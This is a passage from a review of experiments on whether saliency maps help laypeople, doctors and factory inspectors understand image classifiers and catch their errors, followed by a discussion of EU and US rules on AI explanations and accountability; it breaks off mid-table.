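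| Map shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Confused classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Made without the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

This is the best evidence here that maps can teach people something about a model. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points on the husky task, and every method in the table raised it by at least 7 points on the leaf task. Maps made without the model helped little or not at all, so people were learning from the attributions and not just from having something highlighted. But on the third task no method helped noticeably, and Grad-CAM, the best method on the husky task, came last.

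The husky result also fits Müller's finding that the evidence for benefits is most consistent when people look for a bias. However, the background was visible in every picture. In the planted-shortcut experiments, maps did not help people who had not been warned about the cue.

### Would a perfect map help?

Existing attribution methods may be too poor, and people might do better with an ideal map. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) used hand-written rules to make such a map, which they called an oracle. They trained one model to detect trains and buses, and gave another wrong labels so that it learned to detect cars and similar vehicles instead. Participants, who all had some machine learning experience, studied 32 examples and then said which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs.

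The oracle map highlighted a vehicle if the model had reported a train or bus, and some other object otherwise. If the two models agreed, the more confident one got the brighter map. The difference between the two maps therefore always revealed the right answer.

| Map | Shown with examples only | Shown with examples and new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
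| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps chose correctly 67.8 per cent of the time, and none of the six results differed significantly from this after correction for multiple comparisons. But the study had only 43 participants in seven groups, about six per group, and each average had a margin of error of roughly 9 to 10 points, so it does not rule out a useful gain from the oracle map or a serious loss from SmoothGrad.

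It does show that people can fail to find the answer in a map that contains it. Participants who saw the oracle map throughout still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. One person who had seen it with the examples thought that a model was looking for "long horizontal smears". The oracle did seem to help people describe the models, though the groups were small. Five of the 12 people who saw it (41.7 per cent) mentioned the problem with cars, compared with one of the six without maps (16.7 per cent).

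### When people already look in the right place

A later experiment used a model that draws boxes around vehicles in driving scenes. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked 68 people to predict which objects the model would detect, and whether covering part of a vehicle would change the model's output. The participants then studied 32 scenes marked with the model's correct detections, misses and false alarms. Some participants also saw saliency maps. Afterwards, everyone repeated the two tasks with new scenes.

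Both groups got better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering part of a vehicle, but the maps made no detectable difference to how much they improved. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the model would miss. The maps could hardly have helped with that, because such methods usually highlight nothing for an object the model has not detected.

Qi and colleagues also tracked the participants' eyes. Deleting the parts of a scene that people looked at most lowered the model's confidence about as much as deleting the parts that the saliency map ranked highest. People were already looking where the model's evidence was, so the maps had little to add. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one.

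### Deciding what an image shows

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared people who had saliency maps with people who saw only the model's output, and with the model alone, but they had no group that worked without AI. They showed 320 laypeople a photograph, a network's label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Different groups also saw one of the following:

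- a Grad-CAM map,
- a map by Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the network's confidence,
- a map from a separate program that highlights the main object in any picture, without using the network, or
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

The AI-only baseline was a program that accepted every label whose confidence score was above a fixed threshold. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the program judged 80.8 per cent of the labels correctly. People who saw the label and the score judged 84.8 per cent correctly, and people who also saw a heatmap judged 87 to 89 per cent correctly.

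Heatmaps made without the network also helped, so the gain from saliency maps does not show that people learned anything about why the network produced its output. A heatmap may have directed their eyes to the object or made them more cautious. People who saw the maps made without the network were more inclined to reject labels, which helps whenever the label is wrong.

When the task was to identify a dog's breed in a photograph from 120 options, the program was right 81.1 per cent of the time. People given the score alone, or the score and a heatmap, did worse than the program. Only those shown similar photographs did slightly better, at 82.9 per cent. Most laypeople do not know the breeds, and a map that highlights a dog's body does not show them its breed.

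The researchers also used a harder set of dog photographs in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because of deliberate attacks on the network. People who saw only the confidence score judged 61.7 per cent of the labels correctly. Accuracy was not significantly different with Grad-CAM (60.6 per cent), but it was lower with Extremal Perturbation (56.7 per cent) and with similar photographs (57.2 per cent). On the attacked photographs, both saliency maps and similar photographs tended to make people accept the wrong breed.

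In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the names of the classes to stop people from relying on what they already knew. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the experiments, which covered four kinds of visual explanation, two of them heatmaps. When participants saw one output with its explanation, they found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong outputs convincing. When they saw four possible outputs, each with its own explanation, they picked the correct one only about 40 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the explanations contained some useful information. But as Müller points out, participants had nothing else to base their choice on, so doing better than chance is a weak test.

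People still liked having explanations. They would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 per cent more accurate.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which is known to be unreliable. This may affect the 60 per cent figure, but the criticism applies less to the multiple-choice task, where each answer was either right or wrong. The paper's other objections concern explanations that compare an image with pieces of training images, not heatmaps.

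Müller found one kind of image task in which maps consistently helped: teaching people to see a difference they had missed. In experiments by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and by Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), learners who practised telling similar butterflies or birds apart did better in a later test when their feedback included maps. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map helped them choose better moves, while two others made their choices worse by highlighting too few or too many positions.

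### When is it enough to know where?

The huskies and the confused classes differ because a map shows which part of an image matters, but not what about that part matters. If the map for "wolf" highlights snow, the viewer can form the rule "snow means wolf" and apply it to a new photograph without a map. Müller describes the confused classes as two similar species of fox. If the map highlights the face for both species, the viewer learns that something about the face matters, but not which shape or colour leads to which label.

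The leaf task falls between these cases. The two kinds of leaf look alike at first, but people can see the difference once a map draws their attention to the right part of the leaf. Colin and colleagues found that maps became less useful as the features separating the classes became more alike.

Even when the location is informative, a map does not show how much the output would change without the highlighted feature. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason their participants noticed more features but predicted only slightly better. A participant who knows that a network responds to a horse's legs still has to guess what it will do when a fence hides them. The maps were also nearly empty for animals the network had missed, because they could not show what evidence was missing.

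A map should therefore be most useful when knowing where to look is enough to answer the question and the person would not have looked there anyway. Searching for a small target in a cluttered image is a good example. Older research on visual inspection found that correct highlights help people with such searches, while wrong ones do harm. Müller could not tell whether saliency maps have the same benefit, because the review had to exclude the available studies of target detection. Those studies gave people the model's output and the map together, so they did not separate the effect of the map from that of the AI.

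### Do automatic scores identify the useful maps?

Developers usually compare attribution methods by computing scores for faithfulness or localisation, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, none of the faithfulness scores predicted which maps would be useful. To show why a faithful explanation may not be useful, they give the extreme example of a complete list of a network's parameters, which is perfectly faithful but which nobody could use to predict the network's next output.

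In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, localisation scores also correlated weakly, if at all, with people's accuracy. For correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.22 for a Grad-CAM map's overlap with the object, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and 0.21 for the pointing game. For dog photographs, and for Extremal Perturbation on either set of photographs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

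*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on both kinds of test. The 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology, saw three photographs of one kind of object, with the saliency map for each. They then estimated how accurately the network classified that kind of object and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

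| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven automatic scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than the other two methods, but Guided Backprop did best on the automatic scores. Guided Backprop had also failed the 2018 randomisation test, which is a second reason to doubt the ranking by automatic scores. People's trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three methods. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether any of the maps improved people's estimates.

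When the researchers compared different kinds of object within a single method, some scores were associated with better estimates of the network's accuracy. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates for two of the three methods, as was better localisation. But for Grad-CAM and LIME, people's estimates were better when the maps were less stable, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The comparison covered only 12 kinds of object, which may have differed in other ways that made the network's accuracy easier or harder to guess.

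### Maps compared with other explanations

In 25 of the studies that Müller reviewed, researchers compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or with other kinds of explanation. The ordinary maps did worse in 76 per cent of these studies. But many of the researchers had designed their experiments to show the advantages of a new method, so the comparisons were not always neutral.

Similar training images often helped people more than saliency maps did. In a small follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues, six machine-learning researchers who saw similar images judged 76.7 per cent of labels correctly, compared with 68.0 per cent for five who saw Grad-CAM maps. An example can show what the network's label should look like, which a map cannot. But the harder dog photographs showed that examples also have limits. If the examples show a breed almost identical to the correct one, a layperson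 may take them as confirmation of the wrong label.

The most promising results came from explanations that combine a location with a concept. For example, an explanation might mark part of a photograph and show other images in which the model responds to the same thing. Fel and colleagues (2023) tested this combination on the same three kinds of task as Colin and colleagues. It helped people more than ordinary maps did on the biased-model and leaf tasks, but it did not help them understand why a model confuses two similar classes.

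## Do professionals make better decisions with saliency maps?

A radiologist knows much better than a layperson what a diseased lung looks like, and so might be better at noticing when a saliency map highlights the wrong part of one. Researchers have tested this with doctors and factory inspectors and got conflicting results, partly because they compared the maps with different things. A doctor who sees a map has usually seen the AI's prediction too, and some researchers have credited the map with a gain that came from the prediction.

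### How much of the gain comes from the map?

Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The surgeons worked first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy was 82.5, 87.7 and 88.5 per cent. The total gain of 6.0 points therefore has two parts:

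$$88.5-82.5=\underbrace{(87.7-82.5)}_{\text{prediction: }5.2}+\underbrace{(88.5-87.7)}_{\text{map: }0.8}.$$

The map added 0.8 percentage points, or about 7 of the 875 readings, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the explanations led surgeons to change a decision, the new decision was wrong 31 per cent of the time. Ud Din and colleagues report this, but they also cite the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as an example of explanations improving diagnosis. A reader who saw only that comparison would think the map contributed more than seven times as much as it did.

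The same review lists a study of four radiologists as evidence that heatmaps can improve accuracy. The radiologists judged whether 200 suspicious breast lesions were malignant, and their accuracy rose from 75.0 to 77.8 per cent after they had seen a heatmap, the AI's prediction and its certainty. But they saw the heatmap first, by itself, and at that stage their accuracy had not significantly improved. Of the changes they made because of the heatmap alone, 55 per cent were wrong. (They knew more information was coming, so they may have held back some changes.)

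Other studies do not isolate the effect of the saliency map. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they read about 25 per cent faster. Some of this improvement may come from having seen the images before. A heatmap can also reveal the prediction, since a bright patch on a lung suggests that the network has found a tumour there. The researchers would have needed a third reading, with the prediction but no heatmap, to separate the effect of the map from that of the prediction.

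### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The best evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from two randomised experiments that isolated their effect. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, showed every participant the AI's score for each image and showed some a heatmap as well. No group worked without AI, so the experiments can't show whether the AI itself improved people's decisions.

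In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and had about ten seconds per image. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of defective (or diseased) images that people classify correctly, and the share of sound ones. All the figures are percentages:

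| | AI alone | People with AI | People with AI and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards: balanced accuracy | 95.6 | 88.6 | 96.3 |
| Circuit boards: correct outputs accepted | – | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| Circuit boards: wrong outputs overruled | – | 86.4 | 96.9 |
| Lung lesions: balanced accuracy | 82.2 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Lung lesions: correct outputs accepted | – | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Lung lesions: wrong outputs overruled | – | 57.7 | 50.8 |

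With the maps, the factory workers accepted more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones, as the argument from trust requires, without taking longer over each image. With this help, 73 per cent of them did better than the AI alone.

The radiologists also became more accurate, but for a different reason. Senoner and colleagues had predicted that maps would help people both follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. With maps, the radiologists followed more of the correct outputs but also more of the wrong ones. This improved their accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. Its reported rates imply that it classified 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly, missing two lesions and raising three false alarms.

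The benefit would have been smaller with a worse model. The maps raised acceptance of correct outputs by 9.7 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 6.9. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, ordinary accuracy (the share of all X-rays that people classify correctly) rises by

$$0.9\times 9.7-0.1\times 6.9\approx 8.0\text{ points}.$$

If the radiologists had reacted the same way to a model that was right only half the time, the gain would have been 1.4 points.

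The choice of measure also affects whether the radiologists beat the AI. With maps, their balanced accuracy, which gives the 7 X-rays with lesions as much weight as the 43 without, was slightly higher than the AI's. But they classified only about 39.5 of the 50 X-rays correctly on average, compared with 35.5 for the radiologists without maps and 45 for the AI. The AI found 71.4 per cent of the lesions. The radiologists found 90.4 per cent with or without maps, so the maps helped them only by reducing false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed lesion much worse than an unnecessary CT scan would prefer the radiologists with maps to the AI alone, but one that weighed all errors equally would prefer the AI.

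### Do maps protect professionals from wrong advice?

Doctors are susceptible to automation bias even without saliency maps. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) reported on an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside incorrect categories that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy dropped sharply, and the wrong advice could impair radiologists at every level of expertise. A map might help them notice that the advice is wrong.

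AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the most encouraging result, from a study that Filippo Pesapane led and *European Radiology* published in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times: without AI, with AI, and with AI and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers secretly changed 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale that radiologists use for breast cancer risk. The table shows how often the radiologists followed the altered advice:

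| When the radiologist saw the advice | AI without map | AI with map |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a correct first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The maps may not explain the whole fall by half, because every radiologist saw them in the last session. By then they had read the same mammograms twice and had already worked with an AI that was wrong in almost a third of cases. Any effect of growing familiarity with the images or suspicion of the AI would look like a benefit of the maps. The sessions were at least a month apart, which would have weakened the radiologists' memory of individual images but not necessarily their opinion of the AI. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio for following the advice before deciding was 0.56, which would mean a fall from 36.1 per cent to about 24 per cent rather than to 17.8.

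How the researchers created the errors may matter even more, because they changed the recommendation after the network had produced it. If they kept the map for the original recommendation, the mismatch could have helped the radiologists spot the altered advice. When a network makes a mistake itself, the map comes from the same computation, so it may match the mistake.

The study also reports that accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2 per cent without AI to 90.1 per cent with AI and maps. That comparison again combines the effect of the map with the effect of the prediction.

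Heatmaps did not offer the same protection in a much larger mammography experiment. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps, with or without numerical information, did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. People designed the explanations by hand, so this result is also indirect evidence about the maps a real network produces.

### Maps that exposed a biased model

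An experiment with hospital clinicians should have favoured saliency maps, because the maps clearly showed what was wrong with the AI. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. They saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

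Each clinician was to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the models' predictions with or without image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent, and the table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
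|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered only 2.3 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have undone more than half the harm, but the experiment rules out that they undid all of it.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that diagnosed pneumonia from signs of the patient's age, such as bone density. Its saliency map revealed this fault by clearly highlighting areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still followed the model and diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

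The comparison also matters for the standard model, where AI with explanations improved accuracy by 4.4 points but the explanations account for only 1.5 of them. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study with a gain of 1.5 points, apparently this one, and suggest that seeing biased explanations may have made participants less willing to trust the sound ones. That is possible, and it would also happen in a hospital whose AI sometimes relied on the wrong image features.

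### Less confidence, but the same mistakes

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) looked separately at how doctors felt about wrong AI advice and how they acted on it. They asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise five genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. The geneticists first diagnosed each of 18 photographs without help, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. Thirteen of them also saw saliency maps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to the prediction. The predictions came from a real AI, but the researchers had chosen the photographs so that it was wrong about a third of them.

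| Change after seeing the AI | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right (points) | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Confidence when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

On a five-point confidence scale, the maps seem to have made the geneticists a little more doubtful about wrong predictions, as they should be, and a little more confident about correct ones. But wrong predictions reduced their accuracy about as much with maps as without. Sümer and colleagues conclude that the maps prompted users to evaluate wrong predictions critically. If so, that scrutiny rarely changed the final diagnosis. The overall difference in accuracy between the groups was small and well within the margin of error, but with only 13 people in the map group, the study could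 have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### A good map for a wrong answer

A map can look medically sensible while the AI's answer is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were mostly not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

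Three experienced radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was, which is not a measure of its faithfulness.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the average hid effects in opposite directions. When the quality of the map did not match the quality of the advice, participants' accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points, because a poor map made them doubt a correct suggestion and a good map made them believe a wrong one. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing.

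Maps that did match the advice helped only a little. With matching explanations, people who saw both a map and a text did 6.3 points better than people who saw neither, and 4.5 points better than people who saw only the map, so the map alone added about 1.8 points. Written explanations had a more serious problem: they made people more likely to accept wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text than with maps. Participants nevertheless preferred the text and ranked the maps last. They also thought the AI with maps was less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same network.

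A saliency map can help doctors catch errors only if it looks worse when the network is wrong, and often it doesn't. For example, Chapagai and colleagues found that at two of three sites, how strongly a map concentrated on the chest did not distinguish correct outputs from false alarms.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, found a worse result for heatmaps when they surveyed 33 people, mostly physicians and some medical students, about eight kinds of explanation for AI diagnoses. Participants accepted half of the false diagnoses overall, and accepted them most often when shown heatmaps. They also rated heatmaps less understandable than no explanation (2.73 versus 3.24 out of 5) and less helpful for working quickly.

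The ratings are informative, but the finding about false diagnoses is weak. Participants saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation. If the misdiagnosed X-ray shown with a heatmap happened to be difficult, the effect of that difficulty would look like an effect of the heatmap. Researchers could avoid this by showing the same X-ray with a heatmap to some participants and without one to others.

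### When physicians do not act on the AI

Most of these experiments took place outside normal clinical work, but in 2020 an emergency department gave 45 physicians an AI with Grad-CAM maps to help them read chest X-rays for COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate. This is useful evidence about introducing AI into a busy department, but it is weak evidence about the maps, because a map cannot help or harm physicians if they disregard the prediction it explains.

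The same review mentions another clinical study, in which an explainable AI helped grade narrowing of the carotid artery in ultrasound videos. Diagnosis improved significantly across three centres. As with the neurosurgeons, we would need to know how much of the improvement came from the explanations rather than the predictions.

### Why do the results differ?

Five of the experiments report enough detail to show what happened when the AI was wrong. The last two columns give the change in correct responses, in percentage points, when researchers added a map to the prediction. For the six breast radiologists, the figure is instead the fall in automation bias.

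| Participants and task | Baseline without AI? | AI outputs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 factory workers, circuit boards | No | Real | +5.1 | +10.5 |
| 113 radiologists, lung lesions | No | Real | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Yes | Standard or deliberately biased | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| 31 geneticists, facial syndromes | Yes | Real, on selected photographs | −4.4 | +0.8 |
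| 6 radiologists, mammograms | Yes | Real, with 30% altered | – | +18.3 |

(For the hospital clinicians, "right" and "wrong" stand for the standard and the biased model, though a biased model can sometimes be right.)

The large gains in the last column come from the factory study and the mammography study with the fixed order. The factory task was unusual because workers could immediately check the heatmap. It marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and workers could look there to see whether a component was missing. They also had little time, so knowing where to look was valuable. Laypeople recruited online improved by 6.3 points on the same task, nearly as much as the factory workers, who improved by 7.7, so the benefit did not depend much on expertise.

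Grading a brain tumour is different because a neurosurgeon can usually see where the tumour is. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons commented on heatmaps for this task. An MRI examination produces several kinds of image, and doctors give some more weight than others, so the neurosurgeons wanted to know which kind had affected the AI's output. They also expected the map to show which features inside the tumour distinguish one grade from another. A map that only highlights the tumour shows neither, which may be why the maps added so little in the larger experiment with 35 neurosurgeons.

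The effect of saliency maps also depends on how much people already rely on the AI. Without a map, Senoner's radiologists rejected more than a quarter of the correct outputs, so almost anything that made them agree more often would have raised their accuracy. Among doctors who already accept nearly every output, a more persuasive display could improve accuracy only slightly and could reduce it by more. The 2024 experiment with 220 physicians is consistent with this risk, since boxes on X-rays made them agree faster with both correct and incorrect advice.

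Experience does not explain the pattern very well. In Pesapane's study, automation bias fell from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent among the least experienced radiologists, the largest drop of any group. But each group had only two radiologists, and before the maps, the least experienced group showed automation bias in 25 of 60 cases, compared with 18 of 60 for the most experienced. Kayser and colleagues cite one earlier study in which visual explanations helped doctors who did not specialise in the task, and another in which maps did not help people find lung nodules.

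Sümer's results suggest that maps are not most useful on difficult cases, even though people need more help with them. On photographs with obvious signs of a syndrome, the geneticists' accuracy rose by about 14 points after they saw the AI's output, with or without maps. On photographs with subtle signs, their accuracy fell by 2.3 points without maps and by 8.3 with them. The researchers did not test whether this difference between the groups was more than chance. A real difference would be plausible, because a doctor who can't see the sign in a face can't judge whether the map has highlighted it.

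More detailed saliency maps do not necessarily improve professionals' decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with progressively more elaborate explanations. Adding maps of the tumour's location, and then more detailed maps with confidence values, made their diagnoses less accurate than a simpler display without maps. In a separate study with 16 orthopaedists, adding coloured saliency maps to an AI's predictions brought no improvement.

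Finally, a saliency map may help doctors recognise an AI's false alarms by showing what triggered them, perhaps a rib or a blood vessel. But if the AI misses a lesion, a blank or misplaced map can falsely reassure the doctor. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which the AI marked suspicious regions instead of showing saliency maps. When it failed to mark a cancer, the median radiologist's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A saliency map could have the same effect when the network misses disease, because it too draws attention towards some parts of an image and away from the rest.

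## Can a saliency map serve accountability?

If a hospital's AI misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient may want to know what happened, who was at fault and whether it could happen to others. Answering these questions involves several tasks, and a saliency map is not equally useful for all of them:

| Task | What it requires | What a saliency map can add |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a record | The image, the exact model, its output, and what the clinician saw and did | Part of what the clinician saw |
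| Giving the patient reasons | An account of how staff reached the diagnosis and what part the AI played | A location, which few patients could interpret |
| Letting the patient contest the decision | Evidence that the output was wrong, or would have been different with another image | A region to test |
| Assigning responsibility | What each party knew and should have done | Very little |
| Auditing the model | Error rates for each hospital and patient group, and the causes of errors | Hints about a cause that several errors share |

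The image and the exact version of the model are the most valuable parts of the record. With both, an expert can recompute a Grad-CAM map years later and run other tests, neither of which is possible with the map alone. The one advantage of a saved map over a recomputed one is that it can show what was on the radiologist's screen, if the software also logged that it displayed the map.

### Does any law require a saliency map?

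None of the main European or American rules does. They require or recommend useful information and mostly leave its form open.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm would not achieve this, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

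Under the CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a customer whose credit is scored can ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. If courts apply the same standard to images, a plausible but unfaithful map would fail it. Telling a patient how a different image would have changed the output also means running the model on an altered image. Under the same judgment, a company that invokes trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the court or the data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

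Many diagnoses fall outside this right. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the court read the rule broadly, holding that a credit score counts as such a decision if a company "draws strongly" on it. The rule would not normally cover a diagnosis by a radiologist who reads the scan and signs the report, but it might apply if a hospital let software clear X-rays without any human reading them. The credit cases do not settle what happens when a radiologist accepts nearly every output.

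The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that an outside body must assess (Annex I), or because of its use, such as credit scoring or recruitment (Annex III). Diagnostic imaging software usually belongs to the Annex I group. Three articles matter most for explaining and recording its outputs:

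- **Article 12** requires automatic logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists their purposes, which are to identify risks, support monitoring after release and help the organisation using the system to monitor it. A log can serve all three without a saliency map.
- **Article 13** requires makers to design the system so that its users can interpret the output. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks, but they need to describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable".
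- **Article 14** requires human oversight. Its text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help people to interpret an output correctly. It also requires that the people overseeing the system can stay aware of automation bias, which a persuasive map might make worse.

None of these three articles applies to imaging devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A type of device already on the market by then will be exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where other product laws already give equal protection.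 Articles 12, 13 and 14 could then apply only in part to medical devices.

These rules may change again before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, reports that Parliament and the Council decided against this in May 2026. But on 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee voted to remove requirements that duplicate those in device law, and to have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, adds that the committee still wants rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices in hospitals. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would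 follow.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation, but it mostly does not cover medical imaging. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 86*). It therefore does not cover an imaging device that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. However, a medical device can also fall under Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so software that decides whose scan a doctor reads first in an emergency department might qualify. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that operators could also avoid the duty to explain by arguing that their system fits one of Annex III's exceptions, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task.

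Where Article 86 applies, the hospital must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A patient would learn more about that role from "The software ranked your scan as routine, so a doctor read it six hours later" than from a heatmap. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only other parts of the Act. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so probably no one can rely on the right before then.

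In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and its Canadian and British counterparts issued *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding guiding principles. The regulators want makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. The stated aim is to inform everyone who deals with the device about anything that could affect patients' risks and outcomes (FDA, 2024). The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also consists of recommendations, one of which is a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. A maker could follow all of this advice without showing a saliency map.

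### A missed tumour

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray an 8 per cent probability of cancer, below its alarm threshold of 20 per cent, and the radiologist reports the X-ray as normal. Nine months later, a CT scan shows a tumour near the left collarbone. The tumour is visible on the old X-ray to anyone who knows where to look. The stored Grad-CAM map for "cancer" is brightest near the right side of the diaphragm.

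The blank area near the collarbone does not prove that the network failed to respond to the tumour, although the patient's lawyer might conclude that it does. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a network that responded to the tumour but treated it as a harmless scar could leave the same blank area. The bright patch near the diaphragm does not necessarily mean that the network found strong evidence of cancer there, because software usually rescales each map so that its highest value appears red. A peak of 0.02 on this X-ray would look as red as a peak of 2 on an X-ray with an obvious cancer.

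An expert who has the original X-ray and the same version of the network can learn more by replacing the tumour with healthy-looking tissue and running the network again:

| New probability of cancer | What it suggests about the original output |
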